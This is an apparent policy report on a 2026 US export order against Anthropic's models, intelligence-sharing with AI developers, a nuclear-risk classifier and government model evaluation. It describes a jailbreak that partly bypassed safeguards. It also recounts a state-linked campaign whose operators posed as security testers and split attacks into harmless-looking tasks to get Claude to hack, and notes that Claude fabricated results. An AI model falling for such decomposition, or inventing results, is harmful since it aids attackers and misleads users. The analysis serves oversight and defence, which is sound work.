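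Only the intelligence agencies could say much about foreign interest in the model. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* linked the order to fears that China would use or copy the technology. Evidence of an actual Chinese plan would have made the government's case much stronger, but the administration has not made any public.

The public accounts describe CAISI's involvement mainly after the order. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the department's own specialists thought well of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate. The House members asked Lutnick which agencies, contractors and outside evaluators had contributed to the technical finding, and whether anyone had applied the same standard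 to other developers' models.

Lutnick had the formal authority to require a licence, but in practice the NSA seems to have had much of the authority over the technical judgement. Before the order took effect, neither was obliged to test Anthropic's claim that rival models could do the same. An official told Axios that the administration saw no threat in other models because they did not reach the level of Mythos. This did not address the dispute, which was about what users could get out of Fable 5 with its safeguards partly bypassed.

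Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score low on the first measure. Such a scale would let officials and engineers argue about the severity of a flaw separately from what to do about it. Because the companies drafting the scale would have their own products judged by it, the government would need its own testers to check the scores.

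### The G7 and the lifting of the controls

Anthropic's technical staff met officials in Washington from 14 June. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that meetings were planned with the Commerce Department, the CIA and the White House science adviser. It also cites a source familiar with the administration's thinking who believed a change of attitude by the company might be enough to get the models back. If that source was right, the outcome depended partly on deference, which no technical test could establish.

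G7 leaders met at Évian in France that week, and on 17 June Trump, Lutnick and Bessent joined a working lunch on AI with Amodei, Sam Altman and other company heads. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" about the different treatment of non-American users. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said it was in everyone's interest for citizens and companies to use the best models safely. President Macron explored whether trusted partners abroad could have access, according to Bloomberg Law's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

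The participants discussed a US-led effort to coordinate AI standards but made no binding commitments. RUSI says they did not discuss the directive itself, and describes the meeting as an attempt by European leaders to join a conversation between the White House and Anthropic. The terms on which foreigners regained access to the models came out of that conversation.

Lutnick relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June he exempted Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for a list of organisations vetted by the government and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. The restrictions on Fable 5, the public version with more safeguards, stayed in place. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

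On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments by Anthropic recorded in his letter: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and provided no right to a hearing or an appeal.

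Anthropic separately announced an improved filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government early access to future models, staff to help with the testing, and computing power for joint research.

Sources give the length of the shutdown as 18 or 19 days, and both are right. The licence requirement lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, but Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after switching the model off.

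No court ruled on the order. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike it down, arguing that the department had exceeded its statutory powers and that the model counted as informational material. Legion dropped the suit once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from its law firm, Spencer Fane. Anthropic had strong reasons to negotiate instead of waiting for a judgment. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and was already challenging the Department of Defense in court over a separate designation. A short order with severe penalties can thus work even if its legal basis would fail at trial, because the company needs its product back long before the trial ends.

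### Effects on customers and allies

Customers had no part in the talks and no notice of the order. Spencer Fane, which had acted for one of them, points out that many software contracts don't properly cover a shutdown of that length. It lasted too long for the small refunds that suppliers give for brief outages, but might not have lasted long enough to let a customer terminate for cause. The firm advises customers to require a substitute model and to agree in advance who pays for disruption caused by a government order. Customers might also have to check their users' nationality if a similar order came with a narrower exemption.

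The loss was more serious for governments abroad, because some organisations in allied countries had been using Mythos to find flaws in their own systems. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude in *Sovereign by necessity?* that access to the best models is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, even from allies. Most countries cannot build a national replacement, because two states control about 90% of the computing power for frontier systems. Woodward and Rogoyski instead recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own computers, keep open-weight models in reserve and pool resources with neighbours.

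Open-weight models are weaker substitutes, though less so than many governments assume. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a joint evaluation by UK AISI and CAISI of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. Restricting American models in the summer of 2026 therefore still denied foreign users valuable capabilities, but it also gave them a reason to adopt Chinese models, over which the US government has no control.

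Allied governments did not break with Washington over the episode. On 1 July a European Commission spokesman said that the EU wanted closer talks with Anthropic about access to Mythos and was using a cyber model from OpenAI in the meantime. The week before, the EU and several European governments had joined Pax Silica, a US-led agreement on AI supply chains. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) also quotes Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, who wanted strategic partners to help set such controls so that they would not be "something that gets imposed". RUSI expects the episode to strengthen demands for European and British models. The order reinforced efforts that were already under way. The European Commission had a package of measures for technological independence, and a group of British companies had announced plans for a sovereign frontier model.

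### The case for and against the order

Supporters of the order can argue that delay did less harm than a successful attack on a bank or a power grid would have done. Amazon, which had warned officials, knew the model well and had no obvious reason to exaggerate, since it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. The NSA had confirmed that the bypass worked. On the administration's account, Anthropic had turned down a request to act voluntarily, which left export law as the only quick way to compel it. The government can also lift a licence requirement, as it did here, but nobody can undo the theft of data or the spread of a new attack method. Anthropic improved the filter within weeks of the order, which suggests that it could have done more at the start.

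That argument assumes the order prevented attacks. If other models on the market could do the same work, as Anthropic's tests indicate, the order barely hindered attackers and deprived defenders of their best tool. Rozenshtein also points out that controls on foreign employees could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The improved filter does not prove the government right either. Anthropic says the original technique exposed only routine defensive work, and a company may accept a stricter filter simply to get its product back on sale.

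The choice of target drew suspicion as well, because the department restricted only Anthropic's models, months after Anthropic had refused terms that the Pentagon wanted. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to shut Anthropic out. Sacks denied any connection with the earlier dispute and said that the administration valued Anthropic's technology. Amazon's warning and the NSA's review could explain the order without any hostility toward the company. But without published criteria, the department could not easily show that it would have treated OpenAI or Google the same way.

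The scope of the order is the hardest part to defend. Lutnick based it on the threat from military intelligence agencies in a few hostile countries, which Anthropic already tried to keep off its service, yet he applied it to Canadians, Germans and Japanese. The order left Americans free to use the model, so a hostile agency that might pose as a Canadian customer, as the government could argue, could just as well pose as an American one. The order separated people by nationality because export law does, but nationality was a poor guide to who was dangerous.

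Mayer Brown describes an alternative under the same body of law, in which BIS would identify the technical features that worry the government and publish a temporary classification, known as 0Y521, for any model that has them. Every developer would then know the threshold, and the department would have to apply it to Anthropic's competitors too. This would take longer than a letter to one company, and Congress or the courts would still have to settle the dispute over remote access. For a sudden emergency, the stronger case is for a short halt while CAISI repeats the tests, with the order lapsing unless the department explains why it should continue. The June order had no expiry date, and the models came back when Lutnick allowed it.

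## What the intelligence agencies know that companies do not

In his letter of 12 June, Lutnick named foreign military intelligence as the threat, and Anthropic had no way to check whether he was right. Any evidence of what Chinese or Russian officers planned to do with Fable 5 would have come from informants, intercepted messages or hacked networks, which a private company cannot lawfully use. The state's access to such evidence is the best argument for giving it a say over releases. The argument's strength depends on the kind of secret, because some are more relevant to a release and some are much easier to share.

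### Four kinds of secret

The agencies' most obvious advantage is their knowledge of what adversaries want and what they can already do. Releasing a model that finds software flaws adds little to the danger and helps defenders if a hostile service already has its own tools for finding them, but could add a great deal of danger if the service lacks exactly that skill. A company that has tested only its own model would treat the two cases alike. An agency can share its conclusion without the evidence, but even that can expose a source. If only three people knew of a plan, an adversary who learns of a warning about it may suspect that one of them talked.

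A model's instructions for building a bomb are dangerous mainly if they are correct, however clumsily written, and a company can't check that without knowing the facts about weapons. For nuclear weapons, it can't lawfully compile those facts, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats information about their design and manufacture as "Restricted Data", which is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out. Government scientists therefore have to assess the model's answers. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes evaluations of chemical and biological risk in which CAISI and the national laboratories use classified datasets. A bad result could lead a developer to add filters before launch or to hold the model back.

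Secrets about their own cyber operations are the hardest for the agencies to share. Suppose the NSA knows of an unpatched flaw in a common router and uses it to spy abroad. It can test whether a new model finds the flaw. If the model does, many of its users may soon find the flaw too, so the NSA has a reason to want the release delayed. But it cannot explain why to the developer without revealing the flaw.

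Knowledge of espionage against developers matters earlier, when a company decides whether to train a model and where to keep it. CSET considers the most advanced American models vulnerable to theft by the Chinese Communist Party, and expects that securing weights against a state could take years. News of a theft could also reverse a release decision, because withholding the model would no longer keep it from the adversary that stole it but would still keep it from defenders. Agencies can share much of this knowledge, since they can teach a company how they protect their own facilities without revealing a source. CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative has already run exercises on AI incidents with this kind of exchange in mind.

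Secret knowledge can enter a company's decision by four routes.

| Route | What happens | What the company learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared evaluators | Government staff with security clearances probe the model | A verdict, perhaps with advice | It cannot examine the reasoning |
| Classified tests | Evaluators ask questions whose answers are secret | A score | It cannot judge whether the questions were good ones |
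| Sanitised summary | An agency removes sources and details from a report | A general warning | The warning may be too vague to act on |
| Cleared company staff | A few employees hear the secret itself | The full reason, for those few | They cannot explain it to colleagues |

Normally only US citizens can get security clearances, which excludes many researchers at frontier developers. A cleared executive who postpones a launch after a briefing has to ask her board to trust her reason without hearing it. Because the government can withdraw her clearance, she may also hesitate to tell an agency that its evidence looks weak.

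### The nuclear classifier

The best-documented attempt to use weapons secrets in this way began in April 2024, when Anthropic started working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the nuclear stockpile. NNSA staff spent a year "red-teaming" Claude models in a secure environment, acting as hostile users to try to obtain dangerous answers. The partners were also looking for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

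They then built a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email. Anthropic described the design in August 2025. The NNSA listed signs that distinguish questions about weapons from questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. Anthropic turned it into the classifier. They needed test conversations that both could see, but Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy and the NNSA its secrets. So Anthropic generated artificial conversations from the NNSA's examples, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic made corrections, and they repeated the process.

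By Anthropic's figures, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures are consistent only if nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful. A set of 300 would then include about 80 harmless prompts, and a classifier that flags none of 80 harmless prompts could still have an underlying false-alarm rate of almost 4%.

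Even a lower false-positive rate would matter, because almost everyone who asks about nuclear physics has an innocent reason. Suppose that one nuclear conversation in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the classifier catches about 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would flag about 95 dangerous ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false.

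The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of real traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second tool, which summarises flagged conversations together, classed these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught members of Anthropic's red team, who did not know it was running. Anthropic's announcement gives no error rates for live use, so its claim that the classifier works well on real traffic rests on these examples.

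The arrangement gave Anthropic a usable safeguard without giving it a weapon design, and the company offered the method to other developers through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic still cannot tell whether the NNSA's list is complete, because checking it would require facts the company is not allowed to have. The method also suits nuclear weapons unusually well, because one department holds the relevant facts, they change slowly, and the department had no evident reason to want users to obtain them. Software flaws, by contrast, change every week, and the agencies that know about them may want to use them.

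### What companies know about adversaries

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can sometimes see adversaries using it. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a spying operation by users of Claude Code, its programming tool. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company named GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

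The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own, such as scanning a network or checking a password. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing an attack on it, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. Claude also invented some results, including passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its findings.

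Over ten days Anthropic mapped the operation, closed the accounts, warned victims and contacted the authorities. It had seen the instructions, the order of the tasks and when a person intervened. An intelligence agency might have needed a well-placed source to learn this. By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting on dozens of groups it tracks under similar code names. Other developers collect such evidence too. Reuters' *Exclusive-US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* reports that OpenAI warned lawmakers about DeepSeek's attempts to extract capabilities from its models.

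Anthropic, though, could see only what the group did with Claude, and would have lost sight of the operators if they had moved to a model running on their own computers. Its report does not give the evidence for attributing the campaign to the Chinese state, and an agency with sources in China could confirm or correct that attribution. Anthropic also could not tell from its logs why someone had chosen those targets. The government is better placed to know what adversaries intend, but a company may learn more, and sooner, about how they use its model.

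### When the government knew and did not act

Intelligence about an adversary improves decisions only if officials act on it, and the government's record on exports to China is uneven. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, and officials will probably refuse the licence. In 2025 an interdepartmental committee, which decides who belongs on the list, approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, according to Reuters. By mid-June 2026 the Commerce Department had not published the additions. A senior State Department official had told Reuters that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations. People familiar with the matter said that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

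In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating whether Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a large Nvidia customer, was diverting restricted chips to China. According to the government's timeline, summarised in Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), investigators asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed's premises in June, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal case. The government has announced no charges against Megaspeed, which says that inspections found no violations.

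Treasury Secretary Bessent complained publicly on 13 November 2026 that his department, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months. "But Commerce has the pen," he said, according to Shepardson and Chiacu's *Bessent blames Commerce Dept over lack of export controls*. The Commerce Department maintains that it followed proper procedure. Ten days after Bessent's complaint, it added Megaspeed and six related companies to the list, the first additions since October 2025. Megaspeed had known of investigators' interest since the inspection, which weakens the case for delaying the listing so that they could gather evidence in secret.

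Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, 17 months before the government added it to the Entity List. The request for records had reached Nvidia only a month earlier and may have prompted the decision. Nvidia could refuse only its own sales, whereas the Entity List binds every American supplier.

Experts disagree about how much the listing achieved. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, argued that it would hardly affect purchases of Nvidia chips, because the department left out a provision that extends the list to goods made abroad. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports, however, that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, and that Megaspeed's applications now face a presumption of denial.

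The government allowed other sales openly. In December 2025, Trump agreed that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and in January BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Buyers had to screen their own customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government would take 25% of the revenue. By May, the department had approved nearly 880,000 chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. Kessler told Congress in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Nvidia then earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October before halting them.

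On 16 November BIS also moved to close a gap that let Chinese developers rent computing power on restricted chips in other countries. BIS issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The Commerce Department had formal authority over chip exports but had lost some of its real authority to officials who wanted stricter controls.

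Some of this restraint may have been wise. China controls rare earth minerals that American manufacturers need, and a president may reasonably decide that a trade truce is worth more than another blacklisting. But that is a political choice, which he has the right to make because he was elected. He could not have learned how much a truce was worth from better intelligence about DeepSeek. Officials who claim authority over a model because they understand the adversary may likewise be deciding on other grounds.

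### When the judge also uses the flaws

The NSA breaks into foreign networks, often through flaws that the software's makers do not know about, and it also helps protect American networks from such flaws. Its director decides which models count as covered frontier models. A model that finds flaws quickly is useful to the agency, and the newsletter Resilient Cyber relayed reports in 2026 that the NSA was using Mythos. But public use of the same model could expose the flaws that the agency relies on.

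Suppose an undisclosed software flaw gives the NSA intelligence worth 10 a year, but would cause harm of 100 if a hostile intelligence service found it. If the chance of that is 5% a year, the expected harm is 5, and the flaw is worth keeping secret. If a company then releases a model that raises the chance to 30%, the expected harm rises to 30, and the NSA ought to tell the software's maker, which would mean losing a source of intelligence. An agency that counted mainly its own loss would want to delay the release, even if the public would gain from having the flaw found and repaired.

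The government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process is meant to stop any one agency from deciding in its own interest whether to disclose an individual flaw. The White House published the process's charter in November 2017, a step The Washington Times (2017) links to concern about hacking tools that the government had lost and attackers had then used on a large scale. An agency that learns of an unknown flaw submits it to a board drawn from several departments and agencies, including Homeland Security, Commerce, the CIA and the NSA. According to Gizmodo, the members deliberate for five days, or less if an attack is under way, and consider factors such as how likely others are to exploit the flaw. If they choose disclosure, the maker is told within seven business days when possible, according to EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017).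 If they keep the flaw secret, they reconsider every year.

The charter gives priority to disclosure and brings in departments that gain nothing from spying, but the NSA runs the board's secretariat and writes its annual report. The process is also only a policy, which an administration could change "with the stroke of a pen", according to an analyst quoted in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017).

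AI strains the procedure because the procedure handles one flaw at a time. Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, of which only three merited an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"*. A board that spent five days on each of the 271 would need almost four years. It could sort minor flaws in batches, and Mozilla did not need a board's permission to repair its own browser. But the procedure has no step for considering whether the public should have the model that finds the flaws.

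The board's design could be extended to that question, with Commerce and Homeland Security sharing the judgement that Order 14409 gives to the NSA's director. Removing the NSA altogether would weaken the assessment, because people who break into networks for a living are well placed to judge what a model would add to an attacker's abilities. Testers without that experience could mistake routine bug-hunting for a weapon or overlook a real one.

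### Reasons that outsiders cannot check

A developer told that the reason for a delay is classified cannot tell whether the agency is responding to a foreign plot, protecting a flaw it wants left unfixed, acting on a dislike of the company or making a mistake. CSET accepts that the government may want to stay vague about the most advanced capabilities for a time, but warns that too much secrecy would cause mistrust abroad and leave outside groups unable to respond.

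Publishing the H200 licence records exposed the department to criticism but also gave it part of its defence. Export law had kept the records confidential to protect business information rather than intelligence sources. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released them in November 2026 under a provision that lets it do so when secrecy would harm the national interest. Critics noticed that more than 30% of the approved chips were for four companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military firms. Business Today pointed out that only one of the four, Tencent, was on the list when officials approved the licences, which reduces the share to about 17%.

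American courts have partly solved the problem for classified evidence. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), a federal appeals court considered an order that made a Chinese-owned company sell its wind farms near a naval site. The court held that the company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but not to see the classified evidence. Under that rule, the developer in a dispute like the one over Fable 5 could contest the technical findings but would not see any evidence about a foreign service's plans.

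British courts sometimes appoint a "special advocate", a cleared lawyer who sees the secret evidence and argues for the affected party. After seeing it, the advocate generally may not discuss the case with that party without permission. This restriction already seriously handicaps suspects in deportation hearings. It would also cut the lawyer off from the engineers who could say whether the feared attack would work in a dispute over an AI model.

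## What it takes to evaluate a frontier model, and who can do it

Testing a model can settle part of the disagreement between an official who fears an attack and an engineer who doubts it would work. Evaluators define a threat, build tasks that represent it, obtain a suitable version of the model, draw out its full ability, compare it with human experts, test its safeguards and judge how much risk the results imply. A developer has an advantage over outsiders at almost every step, and the larger those advantages are, the less of the work a government can do itself.

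### From a threat to a set of tasks

"Can the model help hackers?" is too vague to test. A testable question might be whether the model can take over a company's network, without further help, when told to by a criminal who already has access to part of it. This specifies the starting point, the goal and the amount of human help. A developer knows what it trained the model on and where early tests gave surprising results, so it can guess which threats to examine first. Outsiders know only what the developer tells them, although an intelligence agency can partly make up for this with its knowledge of what adversaries want.

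The evaluators then need tasks that resemble the threat. UK AISI tests hacking ability with narrow tasks and "cyber ranges". The narrow tasks, set at four levels of difficulty, each test one skill, such as finding a weakness in a website. The cyber ranges are simulated networks in which the model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps, from first exploring a corporate network to controlling all of it. A model that can do each step separately may still fail when it has to link them.

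Evaluators need to score more than the final result. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the testing of AI agents, told AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that earlier methods checked only that result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and so missed serious mistakes along the way. Evaluators also need to look closely at failed attacks, since a model that gets through 22 steps before stopping is far more worrying than one that stops after two.

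A developer can test draft tasks on successive versions of an unreleased model and discard the ones that are too easy. Outsiders often have to finish their tasks before they see the model. But they can keep their questions from the developer, which prevents it from training its model on them, even by accident. UK AISI wrote its chemistry and biology questions privately, and the classified questions that government laboratories use are even better protected.

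### Access and elicitation

The version of a model that customers use refuses many dangerous requests. A refusal shows that the safeguards worked, but not whether the model could have done the task. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several degrees of access.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | Main risk |
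|---|---|---|
| None before release | Test the public product | Evaluators find dangerous abilities only after users have them |
| Black-box | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning and with refusals switched off | An evaluator could misuse the unrestricted version |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal values, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words | The values can reveal the model's size and design |
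| White-box | See all the internal workings and fine-tune the model, which means training it further | Someone could steal the weights or tamper with the model |

Fine-tuning matters because someone who stole the model's weights could also fine-tune it to stop refusing requests. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of the risks of giving this access with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms. Providing the access still takes staff time shortly before a launch, when the developer's staff have the least to spare.

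Evaluators also need enough time with a model. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the longest outside assessments take more than 20 working days. A short test can easily miss an ability that appears only occasionally. If a model succeeds at an attack once in ten attempts on average, an evaluator who tries ten times has a 35% chance of seeing no success. With 50 attempts, the chance falls to about 0.5%.

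Even with an unrestricted model and plenty of time, evaluators can underestimate its abilities if they don't give it good tools, clear instructions and enough computing power. This is the problem of elicitation. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper on its ranges, UK AISI tested the effect of computing power by varying the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes as it works). With 10 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 of the 32 steps on average. With up to 100 million, it completed about 16, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The gain required no special skill from the operator, and the researchers saw no sign that it was levelling off. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens would have underestimated what a patient, well-funded attacker could do.

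Developers have their largest advantage here. They own or rent the computers, and their engineers have worked with the model for months and know which instructions and tools bring out its best performance. They also keep every version. Shortly after UK AISI tested Mythos Preview, it received a newer "checkpoint", a version saved later in training, which performed noticeably better. Customers may therefore receive a different checkpoint from the one a government approved.

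A developer that can elicit a model's full ability may not want to, because a weak result makes the model easier to launch. An impressive hacking score can also be good publicity, so the developer could be biased in either direction. An evaluator who isn't selling the model has neither motive, but is usually less skilled at eliciting its full ability.

### From a score to a risk

Test scores mean little without a human comparison. On UK AISI's private questions, the expert baseline was 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology, so a model that gets half the answers right outscores the experts in both. For hacking, evaluators usually use the time an expert needs to complete a task. UK AISI timed experts on more than a third of its narrow tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Such estimates can be well off. The paper on the ranges puts "The Last Ones" at 14 hours of expert work, while the institute's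 April report on Mythos Preview puts it at 20. Developers have little advantage in making these comparisons, since they have to find and pay the same experts.

Evaluators also test the model with its safeguards on, by trying to get past them. The developer knows how its filters work and can watch them on live traffic, where rare tricks and false alarms show up. It has good reason to guard this knowledge, which would help attackers if it leaked. But outsiders can be good at finding weaknesses, because they do not share the designers' assumptions. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic released with GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found.

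Judging real-world risk from test results is the last and least scientific step of an evaluation. UK AISI's simulated networks have no defenders, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. Real networks often have both defenders and alarms, and according to the British cybersecurity agency cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, current models' attacks tend to be fairly easy to detect. A model that takes over a simulated network can therefore probably attack a small, poorly defended company once someone has given it access, but the test can't show whether it could attack a well-defended target such as a bank.

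To estimate the harm, evaluators would also need to know how many people want to carry out such attacks, how many networks are that weak and how quickly their owners could fix them. The developer knows its customers and release plans, and the agencies know something about hostile services, but neither has good figures for the rest. An official deciding on a release will get from the evaluators a success rate on a simplified problem and an argument about how far it applies to real ones, but not a probability of disaster.

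### UK AISI's network tests

UK AISI's work in 2026 is the best public evidence that a government body can carry out these steps well. It had the range ready before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. When the institute first tested Mythos Preview, it became the first model to complete all 32 steps of "The Last Ones". It did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. GPT-4o, a leading model of August 2024, had averaged 1.7 steps with a smaller token budget. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of the expert-level narrow tasks. No model could complete any of those tasks before April 2025.

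Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The institute pointed out that the failure showed little about industrial systems, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office network before reaching them. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the newer checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" three times.

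Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% after three successes in ten, and 26% to 88% after six, so the rise from three to six could easily be luck. The first completions of "Cooling Tower" are better evidence that the newer version was stronger. A single success is enough to show that a model can take over such a network.

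Like CAISI, the institute cannot demand a model or stop a release, so it depends on developers' goodwill. It has more money, more staff and better connections than CAISI. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, as its interim director. It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which turns findings into advice for companies. The institute is a civilian evaluator that publishes its results, and these ties connect it to people who know how intelligence agencies work.

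### CAISI's resources and independence

Like UK AISI, CAISI tests closed models only by agreement with their developers. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Its May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover joint research and testing before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. They allow developers to supply versions with reduced safeguards but do not require them to.

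FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI's annual funding of $10 million has not risen since fiscal 2024. AP reports that the British institute, UK AISI, has eight times as much. Transformer puts the ratio at almost six because it counts half of a two-year, $10 million federal loan as CAISI funding, which brings CAISI's total to about $15 million for the year. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

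CAISI's small team is nevertheless capable. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared 22 days after the Chinese company released that model, and rated its hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, an American model from February. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed two weeks later, within a week of that model's announcement. The Decoder reports that leading American models produced full working exploits in 20 of the 41 tasks in one part of the test, while neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 produced any. These reports show that CAISI can work quickly, but they are weaker evidence of how well it can examine a closed American model, because anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it without asking the developer.

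CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. It did so after realising where he had worked, according to Washington Post reporting cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) cites a Commerce Department official who said Fall's appointment was always meant to be interim.

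The Burns case shows how hard it is to staff a government body that evaluates frontier models. Most people who have tested unreleased frontier models learned to do so at the companies that build them. If the government excludes them because of their former employers, its evaluators will have fewer ties to industry but less experience. It could instead hire a former Anthropic employee and keep that person out of decisions about Anthropic, as regulators in other fields often do with staff who come from the firms they oversee.

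In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented Executive Order 14409, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times. CAISI had already taken down its announcement of the May agreements at the White House's direction. Its reports on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, still came out in July. In August, members of Congress began asking why the public reports had stopped, and in November AP still described the research as unpublished.

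Agencies have reasons to withhold some results. A detailed report on how a model broke into a network could help an attacker repeat the attack, and the agencies may not want adversaries to know which abilities worry them. These reasons apply much more to attack methods than to a success rate or a list of the tests CAISI ran. UK AISI published both a success rate and a list of tests for Mythos Preview.

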